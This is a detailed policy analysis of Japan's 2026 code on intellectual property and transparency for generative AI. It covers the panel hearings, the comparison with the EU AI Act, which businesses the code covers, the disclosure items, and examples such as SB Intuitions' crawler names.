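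The answers on April 23 were similar. The digital publishers did not answer directly, but said they had sold e-books through foreign platforms under foreign rules for about fifteen years. The broadcasters saw no need to match any one country's system. The recording industry hoped Japan would eventually reach the level of the EU act, which implies it thought the draft was weaker. JEITA called the draft inconsistent with the EU act and often stricter.

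ABEJA gave by far the most detailed answer. Furukawa, who has written about the EU act for lawyers and other professionals, compared the draft with the EU rules item by item. He said the part on training data was the same, but the others differed in either content or audience. The book publishers then objected to comparing the two at all, because copyright law differs from country to country and they thought identical disclosure rules would be odd.

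Article 53 of the EU AI Act is the most useful comparison. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. These providers must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. The table compares these duties, and the EU's code of practice, with the consultation draft.

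| Subject | Consultation draft | EU rules | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training method | Public outline | Documentation for regulators and businesses that use the model | Japan |
| Training data | Public outline | Public summary | Similar |
| Traceability of decisions | Public outline | No counterpart, according to ABEJA | Japan |
| Measures to protect intellectual property | Public account of the measures | Copyright policy, with publication of a summary only encouraged | Japan |
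| Questions about a web address | Principles 2 and 3 | No counterpart in the act | Japan |
| Open-source software | Licence details could replace some disclosures | No exemption from the copyright policy or the training summary | EU |
| Consequence of refusal | Publication of reasons | Possible fines | EU |

JIPA and JEITA were only partly right that the EU limits disclosure to regulators and businesses that use the model. This is true of the technical documentation, but anyone can read the training summary. The European Commission's template for the summary includes a list of the web domains that supplied the most content. JIPA was also only partly right about computing power, because the EU imposes extra duties on the most powerful models but does not limit the Article 53 duties to them.

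ABEJA's comparison is more convincing. Its strongest point was that a company could not reuse its European documents unchanged, because it would have to write a public version of information it now gives business customers under a confidentiality agreement. Furukawa was also right that the act has nothing like Principles 2 and 3. His broader statement that the two systems were completely different goes too far, since he accepted that they matched on training data, which rights holders care about most.

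Overall, the draft made stricter requests than the EU's rules and covered more kinds of business, so the secretariat's description of it as narrower was hard to defend. But the consequences for a business that refused were much weaker. A company that found a request excessive could publish its reasons and carry on, which it could not safely do with a legal duty in Europe.

The recording industry's association read out the views of the IFPI, the international body for record companies, which wanted businesses to disclose where and when they had obtained their data. Atsushi Okada asked why the industry considered this feasible when JEITA and ABEJA did not. The association replied that large technology companies already routinely provided such information, but it would not name them. Some of these companies are business partners of the record labels, so they may share more with the labels than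 with the public.

### The case for the Hiroshima framework

ABEJA also argued that the EU was the wrong standard. Furukawa said that hardly any country apart from South Korea had adopted a law like the EU's. He preferred the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies report on how they manage the risks of advanced AI. It already has a section on copyright. ABEJA said in its written statement that the draft was inconsistent with this framework.

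ABEJA's argument had some force in Japan because the government had planned to follow the Hiroshima process in its own guidelines. Companies that already report under the framework would also save work. One public commenter said that these reports, together with the documents companies publish about their models, already achieved most of Principle 1's purpose.

But the framework would not eliminate duplication, because a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must publish the EU's training summary even if it has filed a Hiroshima report. The framework leaves companies more freedom in how they describe their data, which makes their answers harder to compare. It also gives a rights holder no way to ask about a particular website. This was probably an advantage for ABEJA, which wanted to leave such questions to the courts and bar associations.

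Yosuke Okada ended the April 23 hearing by saying he did not insist on any one standard. The panel had used the EU act as its baseline to discuss whether stricter rules would suit a country that wanted to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI.

The secretariat eventually removed the EU act as the baseline, and the purpose clause of the August draft now cites only Japan's Stewardship Code. Counsellor Fukuda said the secretariat had received various comments comparing the AI code with the EU act, and had deleted the reference to avoid misunderstanding because the AI code was not law. The secretariat kept Principles 2 and 3, so the largest difference from the EU remained. It also added a passage under Principle 1 expressing its hope that the parties will develop internationally consistent ways to make training data transparent. The principle is to apply "for the time being",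 which leaves room for a later common standard from Europe, the G7 or elsewhere.

### From April to August

The next public meeting was on August 18, nearly four months after the second hearing. At the end of that hearing, the secretariat had said only that it would arrange a date. The government kept working on the code in the meantime, but there is little public record of how the text changed.

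The government published its annual intellectual property plan in June. According to *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026), the plan prepared the way for work on the transparency code, along with stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights. Stronger remedies and collective enforcement could matter to the creators who, according to the publishers, had given up on going to court. The government's draft AI Basic Plan also included transparency that helps to protect and use intellectual property. JIPA (2026) supported that item in a comment on June 23 but again raised the protection of trade secrets.

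CODA also continued its campaign. On May 27 it asked AI businesses to check their output for close copies of existing works and, if they found any, to stop training on its members' content without permission. CODA reported that some services produced such copies even from unrelated prompts, so a user could infringe copyright without noticing. When its testers asked a service what an image or video showed, the answer sometimes named the original work. Such an answer could help a rights holder argue that the business had used the work, although a model can also recognise a character from other pictures or descriptions.

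The secretariat was also consulting people in private. On August 18 it told the panel that it had based new exceptions for specialised business systems on needs it had gathered from those concerned. Atsushi Okada said he had discussed some of his points with the secretariat beforehand, and Director-General Nakahara thanked the parties for their part in the negotiations. Two days later BSA praised the government for its repeated discussions with stakeholders and welcomed the new text for reflecting some of BSA's proposals.

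None of this shows that industry had better access than rights holders, and the exceptions addressed objections JEITA had already made in April. But the secretariat did not tell the panel whom it had consulted or what each group had requested. The public could follow the April arguments in detail but saw the revised text only after most of the negotiation was over.

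## Which businesses the code covers

The consultation draft covered nearly everyone who offered generative AI to the public in Japan, including many companies that only adapted someone else's model. By August 2026 the secretariat had added exclusions for subcontractors, researchers, systems for a corporate group, and some systems for a particular industry. It had also rewritten the existing exclusion for systems built for a single client. These exclusions matter because a business outside the code doesn't have to publish or explain anything under it, and each business decides for itself whether the code covers it.

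### The old and new definitions

The table compares the final code with the consultation draft in the Cabinet Office's *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*. The secretariat had already replaced "AI" with "generative AI" in December.

| Point | Consultation draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds a generative AI system by developing models, collecting data, training and testing, and offers all or part of it to the public | Builds a generative AI system and has in substance offered it to the public |
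| Provider | Tests, connects, supplies, supports or operates generative AI, and offers the public a service containing it | Has offered the public a service containing generative AI |
| Subcontractors | No exclusion | Normally outside if they do only part of the work |
| Research without a public offering | No separate exclusion | Outside |
| System for one client | Outside if only the client uses it | Outside if it uses only the client's data, and only the client or a limited circle it chooses uses it |
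| System for a corporate group | No mention | Outside on similar terms, if the members that supplied data allow its use |
| System for one industry | No mention | Can be inside, unless it is very unlikely to produce infringing output |
| Business based abroad | Inside if it serves Japan | Inside if it serves Japan |

The old definitions listed the tasks involved in making or running an AI system. The secretariat moved most of that list into the exclusions, so the code now normally doesn't cover a company hired to do only some of those tasks.

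In both versions, coverage depends on the word "public". The Japanese August draft defines it as unspecified people or a large number of specified people. The Japanese text is official, but the provisional English translation of the final code refers more loosely to "specific groups", which could wrongly suggest that a service for two or three named clients is always public.

### Subcontractors and researchers

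A company does not count as a developer if a developer hires it for only part of the work, such as collecting data or training a model, and it delivers the result to that developer. A similar exclusion applies to companies that test a system, connect it to other software or support its users on behalf of a generative AI business. Both exclusions apply only "in principle", and a subcontractor is still covered if it has in substance offered the system or service to the public itself.

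In his seminar slides *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード*, Masayuki Watanabe (2026), a lawyer who is not on the panel, advised software contractors to settle this in their contracts. He distinguished delivering a finished product to a client from running a service under one's own name.

The exclusion also covers firms that developers hire to gather training data. The newspaper association had told the April 21 hearing that these firms make it harder for publishers to protect their articles. Such a firm now has nothing to publish under the code, but the developer that hired it should still name any third-party crawlers the developer used. The exclusion therefore does little harm if the developer accepts the code, but if the developer doesn't, the publisher can't turn to the subcontractor instead.

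The exclusion for research had little effect on who is covered, because the consultation draft already required a public offering. It confirms that the code does not cover a university or company laboratory that does not offer its models to the public. A researcher who posts a model for anyone to download is probably covered, because the definition of a developer includes individuals as well as companies, whatever their purpose.

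### Companies A, B and C

The code uses hypothetical companies to explain the harder cases. In the first, company A offers a general-purpose AI system to the public. Company B licenses the system, adapts it to company C's internal work using C's data, and supplies the adapted system to C. The code does not cover B, provided that the system generates its output solely from C's data.

In the second example, C offers the system only to its own customers, for instance as a chatbot, and the code doesn't cover C here either. The two examples are somewhat hard to reconcile, because the first system is for C's internal work and the second is for people outside the company.

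The condition on B is hard to apply because B's system still relies on A's model, which learned its language and general knowledge from other data. Many business chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The documents may all belong to C, but the model's earlier training still affects the answer. The lawyer Masayuki Watanabe warned that even an ordinary system of this kind might not meet the condition.

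Read literally, the condition would exclude almost nobody who starts from a general model, which would make the example pointless. The main rule supports a more lenient reading because it concerns systems that a business has specialized using only one client's data. B can do that even if A trained the underlying model on large amounts of web data. The secretariat probably meant, and should have written, that B must not add material from elsewhere or let the system draw on such material for its answers.

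The rule also became stricter about data. The consultation draft required B to use the client's data, but the rule now says "only" the client's data. The secretariat also allowed more people to use the system, which the draft had limited to the client. A contractor that improves a client's system with public web pages had a fair claim to be outside the code under the old wording, but now has a weaker one.

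The corporate-group rule applies the same idea to companies that pool their data. The code doesn't cover an assistant shared by a parent company and its subsidiaries if the assistant uses only their data, serves only the group or a limited set of users the group chooses, and has permission from the companies that supplied the data.

### Companies D to L

Company E is the main example of a business that remains covered by the code. It licenses a general-purpose system from company D, adapts it for industry X, and supplies it to companies F, G and H in that industry. The August draft states that E is a generative AI business. The Cabinet Office's English translation of the final code omits that sentence, but the next sentence still limits what E has to do "as" a generative AI business, so E still counts as one.

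Three customers are not a large number, and the example doesn't explain why E is serving the public. But E would presumably sell to any company in the industry, which would make its customers unspecified people. A contractor that builds a system for three particular clients and refuses all others would have a better argument that the code doesn't cover it.

E is responsible only for what it added to D's system. According to Masayuki Watanabe, this could include further training data, documents for retrieval, or output filters. E does not have to describe how D trained the general model, and it may not know. The code is written on the assumption that D will follow the principles for that part.

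This division of work is sensible, but it leaves a gap if D never accepts the code. One public comment had proposed that a business disclose only its own additions if the company behind the model already offers disclosures and a contact point that meet the code. The secretariat adopted the limit without that condition. E can therefore do everything the code requests while D publishes nothing, and an illustrator worried about the general model would learn little from E's disclosures.

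The remaining examples concern systems that are very unlikely to produce output that infringes someone's rights. An industry-specific system is outside if, "at an extremely high frequency", it produces either of two kinds of output:

- Output in which nobody can directly perceive the creative expression of an existing work.
- Statistics, inferences and similar information to support decisions.

The code also does not cover a system for companies I, J, K and L in industry X if the system generates output solely from data those four companies supplied and its maker provides it to them. The four need not belong to one corporate group. Their case differs from that of F, G and H because E's system also draws on a general model and the example places no limit on E's data. In practice, a system for I to L would probably start from a general model too, so it would raise the same question as company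 B's system.

| Company | Role | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Offer general-purpose systems to the public | Inside |
| B | Adapts A's system for C with C's data | Outside, if the output comes solely from that data |
| C | Offers the adapted system only to its customers | Outside |
| E | Adapts D's system for industry X and supplies F, G and H | Inside, but only for what it added |
| Supplier of I, J, K and L | Builds a system from their data and supplies it to them | Outside, if the output comes solely from that data |

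The code gives no figure for "extremely high frequency", and a high percentage of harmless outputs does not necessarily mean low risk. If a service made a million images and 99.9% were harmless, it would still produce a thousand that were not, and rights holders would care about those. Masayuki Watanabe thought that credit scoring, fault detection and demand forecasting would fit the exemption well, but he advised caution for tools that generate text, code or images, even for office work. Many scoring systems do not use generative AI, so the exemption matters mainly where a company uses a generative model for scoring or similar analysis.

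### Businesses based abroad

The secretariat kept the rule on foreign businesses. The code covers a business without a head office or principal office in Japan if it offers its system or service to Japan. That includes any service that Japanese nationals can use, so a business can be covered even if it has no Japanese-language website or local subsidiary.

Fair competition was one reason for covering foreign firms. The newspaper association said that the services it strongly suspected of disregarding the Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance were mainly foreign, and that this was unfair to businesses that followed the guidance. One public commenter argued that a code applied in practice only to Japanese companies would harm the national interest. The association and the commenter wanted different things from the code, but neither had a reason to exempt foreign firms.

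The division between D and E is another reason for the code to cover foreign companies. Many Japanese services use models from American companies. If the code applied only to companies in Japan, it would cover the Japanese company that adapted a model but not the American company that trained it.

The rule also avoids a problem in copyright law. Tatsuhiro Ueno had pointed out in April that Japanese law may not apply to training abroad. Whether the code applies depends on where a business offers its service, regardless of where training takes place. This wide reach places little burden on the government because the code is voluntary, and foreign businesses may or may not follow it.

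### The case for a narrower code

JEITA, the electronics industry association, made the most detailed case for exclusions. At the April 23 hearing it described how a member might build a business in three stages. The company first adds its own data to another firm's language model and uses the result internally. Next it adapts the system for one customer, using data the customer has agreed to share. It then offers the service to many customers and improves it with their information and sometimes with public information. JEITA regarded the first two stages as ordinary contract work that the code did not cover.

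JEITA argued that even this last stage carried a very low risk of infringement, because the company was using its own data or data it had permission to use. It wanted the code to start with the areas where problems had already appeared. It also found the single-client exclusion unclear. A service might have many customers but use retrieval to answer each one from that customer's own documents, and JEITA could not tell whether that counted as one client's data.

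Its argument is strong for the data the company adds but weaker for the service as a whole, since the company didn't train the language model and cannot vouch for what went into it. Public information at the last stage may also include other people's works. The secretariat's treatment of company E deals with this fairly well, because E is responsible for its additions and D for the model. But JEITA's member would still have to prepare disclosures for a service it considers low-risk.

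JEITA's other example was physical AI, meaning AI for robots and other machines. Companies train it largely on industrial know-how that does not circulate widely and that they normally obtain with permission. Describing that data could help competitors more than novelists or musicians. Toshiko Takenaka, a law professor and panel member, told the panel on August 18 that her greatest worry had been the inclusion of physical AI data with a low risk of copyright infringement. She welcomed the new exclusions and was content to settle the remaining uncertainties in practice.

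The AI company ABEJA was concerned about its customers. Its lawyer gave the example of an online health food or cosmetics shop that adds a chatbot to answer questions. Under the consultation draft, he said, the shop would have to publish detailed information about AI despite having no expertise in it. It would then ask the start-up that supplied the chatbot for help, and the start-up might not have a lawyer either.

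Several exclusions match requests in the Cabinet Office's summary of public comments. Commenters had asked about group companies and single business clients, and wanted companies that adapt a model to be responsible only for what they add. The secretariat did not accept the broadest proposals. One would have limited the code at first to companies whose main business is developing and offering foundation models, which are general models that others build on. Another would have excluded companies that offer services using someone else's model. Either proposal would have excluded company E entirely, along with much of the AI that people in Japan use at work.

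In January, the software industry group BSA commented that the consultation draft's scope was markedly broader than that of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On August 20, it welcomed the new text as a shift toward situations where intellectual property was at risk, but still wanted clearer exclusions.

### What "limited circle" means

The panel's questions about scope on August 18 began with the rule for one client's data, which lets the client share the system with a limited group it chooses. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, Atsushi Okada, the lawyer on the panel, thought the exclusions would reassure AI businesses but found their logic hard to follow. He asked whether the phrase explained the word "public" or created a separate exception as a matter of policy.

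The phrase "limited circle" is hard to read as an explanation of "public". A large number of specified people also count as the public, so the circle would have to be a small number of specified people. But the chatbot example lets company C serve all its customers, however many there are. Ueno read the phrase as roughly equivalent to "specified people", which leaves the same difficulty.

The secretariat did not say directly whether the rule clarifies the definition of "public" or creates a separate exception. The rule begins with a statement that it is there for clarity, but its chatbot example goes further than the definition would allow. A separate exception seems the better reading. A telephone company with millions of customers could then offer them a chatbot based on its own manuals without being covered by the code. The exclusion would be large by number of users, but there is little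 reason for such a chatbot to reproduce a manga or a song.

Two days later, BSA pointed out that a city hall's chatbot may also serve people thinking of moving to the city, and a hospital's may serve patients' relatives and visitors. BSA proposed adding prospective customers and other groups with limited characteristics to the example. It also wanted the example to name company B as well as company C.

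The final English text includes neither change and still does not define a limited circle, so it is unclear whether the code covers ABEJA's online shop. The shop's chatbot may use only the shop's own data, but anyone can open the website and ask a question before buying anything. The shop could argue that visitors are potential customers, but the example mentions only customers. It is odd that the secretariat left this out, since a shop's chatbot was one of the clearest cases put to the panel.

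### Why the low-risk exemption stops at industry-specific systems

Atsushi Okada also asked about the exemption for systems that are very unlikely to produce infringing output. The exemption appears under the heading on industry-specific systems. He could not see why it should apply only to those systems, and thought some readers would assume it applied to everyone.

The secretariat replied that without the restriction the code might protect far too little. It also said, correctly, that a system for one industry can still be a service to the public, but this did not explain the restriction.

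Ueno pressed the point, asking why a business that deserved an exemption because its output almost never infringed should lose it by serving the general public. The secretariat again explained that serving one industry does not stop a service from being public, and confirmed that the industry condition applied to the whole provision. Ueno accepted the explanation about the public, but the secretariat had not answered his question about fairness.

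Yoshiyuki Tamura then returned to physical AI, saying he saw no need to require a robot system to specialize in one industry. He suggested moving the example about output without creative expression out of the industry section. The secretariat said companies were currently developing physical AI industry by industry. Tamura replied that more general systems would be desirable, so a text meant to encourage innovation should allow for them.

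The secretariat gave its main reason only then. It had defined low-risk systems quite broadly, and some businesses might use a general exemption to get around the purpose of the code. It promised to keep Tamura's point in mind for later revisions. Tamura said he understood the reasoning but had not really changed his view.

The concern about evasion is reasonable. Many general chatbots and image generators have filters, and their owners could claim that nearly all their output is harmless. The secretariat does not check such claims, so a general exemption might cover the services that most worried rights holders. Public commenters had seen a similar danger in the old exception for open-source software. One warned that a business could retrain an open-source model on its own data and then refuse to disclose that data, citing the open-source label.

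But restricting the exemption to systems for a single industry is a poor way to prevent this. The owner of a tool that makes pictures for advertising or game development could claim the exemption if they considered infringement rare enough. A robot system that works in both warehouses and hospitals might not qualify, although it produces movements, not pictures. Tamura's suggestion would have worked better because it depended on the kind of output. The secretariat could have exempted systems that cannot produce creative expression, whatever their industry, and kept the industry condition for those that can but rarely infringe.

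Toshiya Watanabe, the chair, asked the secretariat to prepare answers to members' questions for publication. The restriction stayed in the final code of August 25, where the exemption still appears under the heading on industry-specific systems, but the exemption's own wording does not mention it. The maker of a general low-risk system could therefore quote the exemption and claim that the code does not cover it, and would have to read the minutes to learn that the secretariat disagreed.

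## What businesses are asked to publish

A business that accepts Principle 1 publishes an outline of its models, training data and crawlers on its own website. It also reports on nine measures to protect intellectual property. The secretariat wrote short sample disclosures to show how much detail it had in mind. Rights holders doubted they would learn much from such brief answers, while AI businesses worried about having to give longer ones.

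### Models, training data and accountability

The table lists the items in the Cabinet Office's translation of the final code, next to the answers in the Cabinet Office's *Summary of disclosure items Specific examples*.

| Item | What the business describes | Specimen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Identifier and version | A name followed by "Ver2.1" |
| History | Release date, past versions and revisions | Dates of the release and of one fix |
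| Architecture and design | Third-party licenses used in development; hardware, software and licenses needed to run the model | "Transformer architecture", the name of the licensor, and the memory and software required |
| Terms of use | Intended, restricted and prohibited uses | No use that breaks the law, with a link |
| Training process | Training methods | A few sentences on next-word prediction and later adjustment with human feedback |
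| Training data | Types of data, private and public datasets, other sources, and synthetic data | Text, images, audio and video; web crawling "conducted"; private data under license; names of a public dataset and a data provider |
| Crawlers | Purpose, collection period and names, including third-party crawlers | Crawler names, with the date each began collecting |
| Accountability | How far people can trace decisions about the system, and who is responsible | The chief AI officer is responsible; the rest refers to internal rules |

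On August 18 the secretariat told the panel that the specimens would serve as the reference form for complying or explaining, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. A business that follows them can therefore reasonably say it has complied.

The sample entry on the training process could describe almost any large language model. The one on training data is a little more informative because it names a public dataset and a data provider. For web crawling, though, a business only has to write "conducted", which tells an illustrator that it collected web pages but not whether it collected hers. The crawler item is more specific and probably the most useful to rights holders, who can copy the crawlers' names into robots.txt.

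The accountability item worried businesses more than the specimen seems to justify. JEITA, the electronics industry association, told the April 23 hearing that its members might have to change their internal rules if they had to publish how they made decisions. According to one public comment, approval documents and notes of client meetings are nearly always trade secrets. In the specimen, a business states only that it keeps logs of model evaluations and documents its work under its own regulations. It doesn't have to publish those regulations, which should reassure AI businesses but leaves everyone else with very little information.

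### Trade secrets and the level of detail

The newspaper association wanted rights holders to be able to identify the datasets a business had used. The broadcasters considered disclosure about training data essential to stopping businesses from using works without permission. The specimen names a public dataset but leaves private ones unnamed, so one public comment was only partly right to complain that nobody could identify a dataset from the specimens.

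The IFPI, the record companies' international body, asked for much more than the outline the secretariat had in mind. It wanted descriptive details of each item of training data, the date the business obtained it and the web address it came from, unless the business had trained on everything in a domain. Such a list would help a record label find its own songs, but it would be enormous for a model trained on much of the web.

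AI businesses said much of this information was secret. According to the Cabinet Office minutes of April 23, JEITA argued that companies often train on their own know-how, so even describing how they obtained the data could weaken their position. A company could refuse by citing trade secrecy, but JEITA noted that some people already objected to blanket refusals.

The software group BSA also warned that attackers could adapt their methods if they knew how a business had trained a model and set its parameters. The Cabinet Office's consultation draft had listed parameter settings, including the inference process and the basis for decisions, under the training process. The secretariat deleted them from the final code. The deletion was a clear concession to AI businesses, but it probably did rights holders little harm, because parameter settings don't show whose works a business used.

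The Recording Industry Association of Japan warned that the exception for trade secrets could make all three principles meaningless, because each business would decide what counted as a secret and nobody outside could see how it had decided. It wanted the level of detail to reflect the needs of rights holders as well as the commercial importance of the information. The newspaper association did not think the requested detail was excessive, and pointed out that a business facing real harm could explain why it was withholding something.

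The record companies' warning seems justified. The secretariat does not check the disclosures. On August 18 it told Yosuke Okada, who heads the AI company ABEJA, that information was close to a trade secret if disclosing it would mean losing a technical advantage over competitors, and that each business would judge whether this prevented disclosure.

The secretariat's only example of an explanation doesn't set much of a limit either. In it, a business declines to name the company that licensed a model to it, because the contract is confidential and the model is at the core of its business. The Japan Intellectual Property Association (JIPA) said that anyone would accept a confidential contract as a reason, so the example did not help with less obvious cases. The second reason is more troubling, because a business could use it to withhold information about almost anything valuable. The example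 also fits poorly with Principles 2 and 3, under which a provider that cannot answer a question names the developer of its model.

On August 18, Koji Okumura, a law professor on the panel, asked for more examples. The secretariat replied that adding them immediately would be difficult but that it would work on publishing answers to common questions. The final specimens still contain only one explanation.

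### What a rights holder learns from "Transformer"

At the April 23 hearing, ABEJA's lawyer, Naohiro Furukawa, asked how many visitors to a company's website would know how a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, differed from an LSTM, an older type. He also asked what they would learn from either term about the protection of intellectual property. ABEJA had considered the question and found no answer. He also objected that details of the architecture could be confidential.

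His first two points are persuasive, since an illustrator could hardly use the word "Transformer" to decide whether to block a crawler or sue its operator. But they weaken his objection about confidentiality, at least for the specimen, because a label shared by most language models is not much of a secret.

One public comment asked the secretariat to state that a broad label such as "Transformer-based" or "diffusion model" (a common type of image generator) would be enough. The specimen already allows such a label, but the secretariat did not add that statement to the code, so a cautious business might still wonder whether it should say more.

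The rest of the information about models does little for creators but is more useful to customers. A company choosing an AI supplier may want to know which licenses and hardware it needs and which uses of the model are prohibited. Another commenter hoped that buyers would use the disclosures when vetting suppliers. Helping buyers fits the aim of encouraging companies to use AI.

### Crawler names and data for retrieval

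Rights holders gained one addition to the training data item. The newspaper association had asked for it to cover stored documents used for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the final code includes data used in RAG among the types of data. This matters to newspapers because an AI search service can use today's articles without training a model on them. The English specimens contain no example for RAG, so it is unclear whether a business could write just "news articles" or should name its sources.

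Publishing crawler names was more controversial. The Cabinet Office minutes of April 21 include a public comment warning that website owners could use the names to see which business had collected what. If the owners made this public, competitors might learn which sites a developer valued. Another commenter supported publication because rights holders, and companies that manage automated visitors for them, need to identify crawlers accurately.

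Tatsuhiro Ueno, a copyright scholar on the panel, pointed out that companies often already publish the names of their search crawlers, and asked whether this had caused the same problem. BSA said it was still checking with its members and could not give a clear answer.

The concern about secrecy seems fairly weak. A website owner sees only the visits to its own site, so many owners would have to combine their records to reveal a developer's overall strategy. The newspapers' problem is more immediate, because they cannot list an unknown crawler in robots.txt and have trouble collecting evidence about it. The newspapers also reported that some crawlers used false names. Publishing the correct names would not stop this, but it could make crawlers that use their real names easier to recognize.

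The secretariat kept the item but did not adopt a proposal that businesses also publish the history of their crawling policies. That history would have helped an owner find out what rules a crawler followed when it visited years earlier.

### The nine protective measures

Under the second half of Principle 1, a business reports what it has done about each of nine measures. The table compares the wording of the measures with that in the consultation draft and shows who wanted something different. It leaves out small differences that probably come from the translation.

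| Measure in the final code | Specimen answer | Change since the consultation draft |
|---|---|---|
| Principles on intellectual property, with a responsible team and a yearly review | Links to the principles and the review | None |
| No infringement when using data, including for training | A process to prevent infringement and a clause in the terms of use | None; JIPA wanted "as far as possible" |
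| Crawlers that obey paywalls and robots.txt | Compliance with both, with a link to the policy | "Respect" for paywalls removed; slightly favors AI businesses |
| Training logs kept for a certain period | "Keep logs for the duration of use" | None; record companies wanted specific rules |
| Efforts to avoid crawling pirate sites | Exclusion of sites after reports from public bodies; contact with rights holders' groups | None; the IFPI wanted a clear ban |
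| Technology to prevent infringing output, as far as possible | A filter | None; broadcasters wanted details published |
| Watermarks and other proof of origin, as far as possible | Both C2PA and watermarks in use | None; some commenters wanted the item deleted |
| Advice to users not to use output they think infringes | A clause in the terms of use | None |
| A contact point for rights holders, with clear requirements and records | A link to the contact point, and records kept | None; broadcasters wanted businesses to remove infringing output themselves |

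Rights holders and AI businesses had both asked for amendments, but the secretariat changed little. Rights holders kept all nine measures but did not get stronger ones. AI businesses had already gained the qualifier "to the extent possible" for output technology in December 2025.

The paywall measure is the only one whose meaning may have changed. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of disclosure items Specific examples* for the consultation draft listed respecting paywalls and using crawlers that follow robots.txt. The final specimens list using crawlers that follow both. The older wording might also have covered a business that bought paywalled articles from a data supplier, whereas the new wording covers only crawlers. The English translation of the final code is less clear and could be read as letting a business choose between paywalls and robots.txt, but the specimens don't support that reading.

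In April, Yoshiyuki Tamura, a law professor on the panel, suggested two additions that the final code does not include. He wanted the text to mention crawlers that serve both search and AI training. He also wanted it to refer to standardized instructions, because businesses could not be expected to recognize every machine-readable format someone might invent.

Yosuke Okada raised a different concern on August 18, saying that the idea of including robots.txt had come from the EU AI Act, which the code no longer followed. But Japan's copyright rules already require search engines to obey the file, and newspapers would want AI crawlers to obey it whatever Europe did.

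### Pirate sites and training logs

In the sample text on pirate sites, a business reviews and excludes sites when public bodies or others supply information about them, and exchanges information with rights holders' groups. This approach is rather passive because it depends on someone else finding the sites first, but it would help a small developer that cannot investigate every site. It also matches JIPA's request for public bodies to share such information.

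It may also miss many illegal uploads. The broadcasters told the April 23 hearing that their survey had found large numbers of them on major platforms and social media as well as on pirate sites. A developer could avoid every known pirate site and still collect an illegally uploaded television program from a popular video service.

The code does not specify how long a business should keep its training logs, which are records of how it trained its model. A footnote cites the government's AI Guidelines for Business, which recommend considering the technology, its uses, and the need to investigate accidents and prove liability. The Recording Industry Association wanted the code to specify how and how often businesses should record training data, and how long they should keep the records. A public commenter preferred a period based on risk. The secretariat only updated the footnote to cite a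 newer edition of the guidelines.

The specimen's "duration of use" is ambiguous. If it means how long the model is in use, a business could delete the logs as soon as it withdrew the model. A copyright owner might discover an infringing image later, and without the logs the business might be unable to answer a request under Principle 2 or 3.

### Output filters and watermarks

AI businesses and rights holders came closest to agreement on output filters. BSA told the panel that many models already came with filters, hidden instructions and contract terms to reduce the risk of similar output. It wanted the government to promote such measures instead of requests about training data. The broadcasters also wanted filters, but thought businesses should publish exactly what they had done.

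The specimen doesn't require such precision. A business can simply report that it has a filter, which reveals little about how well the filter works. OpenAI could probably have given the specimen answer for Sora 2, even though CODA's testers got around its restrictions by rewording their prompts.

Watermarks are hidden signals in a file, and C2PA is a technical standard for recording a file's origin and editing history. One public commenter wanted the secretariat to delete this measure, arguing that the technologies were immature and easy to remove. Yosuke Okada made a similar point on August 18, and the secretariat did not respond before the discussion moved on. The broadcasters wanted to keep the measure, partly to combat fake news footage, and the recording industry wanted labels on AI-generated content.

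The secretariat's wording is a reasonable compromise, because a business need only use these technologies as far as possible. People can remove a watermark, but many won't bother, so it can still help a newsroom identify some fake videos. It is less useful for copyright, because it can show that an image came from an AI system but not whose drawings the developer used to train that system.

### The additions of August 2026

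The secretariat made larger changes to the text around the items. It added to Principle 1 that a business does not have to disclose sensitive information, meaning trade secrets and information about safety or security. Toshiko Takenaka, a law professor on the panel, praised the clarification and said it resolved a concern that JEITA and JIPA had raised.

The consultation draft had already stated in its general part that AI businesses would not have to disclose "information belonging to them", including trade secrets. The new clause is easier to find and mentions security, but it covers sensitive information, which is a narrower category. A business that wants to withhold something ordinary therefore has a weaker basis for doing so than before.

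The secretariat also added that a business unable to disclose part of an item must explain why. This favors rights holders, because a business that complies with most of Principle 1 should not leave the gaps unexplained. It does not solve the problem of trade secrets, because the explanation may be brief and nobody checks it.

Under the next addition, which is more favorable to AI businesses, everyone should promote orderly dialogue and should not immediately criticize a business "solely" because it has withheld some items. Public commenters had warned that a business could suffer reputational damage even if it published its reasons for withholding them.

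The plea is understandable for a start-up with a genuine secret, but it is hard to reconcile with the expectation that the market will reward good disclosure, because customers can hardly reward the best businesses without thinking less of some others. The plea has no legal force, and its wording still allows a newspaper to criticize a poor explanation or a business that withholds nearly everything.

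Principle 1 also applies only "for the time being", which leaves room for a later international standard. BSA had told the panel about related work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Publishers, music and film companies, and software firms were discussing a way for owners to refuse AI training more clearly than they can with robots.txt. It is hard to say whom the phrase favors. AI businesses could use a new standard to argue for fewer Japanese requests, but rights holders could hope for a standard that requires more detail about datasets.

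### SB Intuitions' disclosure of its crawlers

SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models, was one of five businesses that notified the secretariat on October 26, 2026. It accepted the code for its Sarashina3 series and other models, Akinai reported. Its website shows what a useful answer to the crawler item can look like. SB Intuitions' *Our Crawlers* describes two programs:

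| Name | Purpose |
|---|---|
| SBIntuitionsBot | AI development and information analysis |
| SBIntuitions-SearchBot | Visiting websites to answer a user's question in the Sarashina service, sometimes with links; no use of the information in AI development |

The company says its crawlers follow robots.txt. A newspaper can therefore block the first crawler to keep its articles out of future training but allow the second, which may bring it some readers. A broadcaster that expects to lose visitors to AI answers can block both. Using two names also avoids the problem Tamura had raised, where a single crawler serves both search and training.

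The crawler names are less helpful to someone who wants to know what was collected in the past. A crawler's name doesn't show which sites it visited, and blocking it now doesn't remove pages it has already collected. The page was online in April 2026, before the government adopted the code, so Principle 1 did not prompt the company to create it. The code could still lead other businesses to publish such information for the first time.

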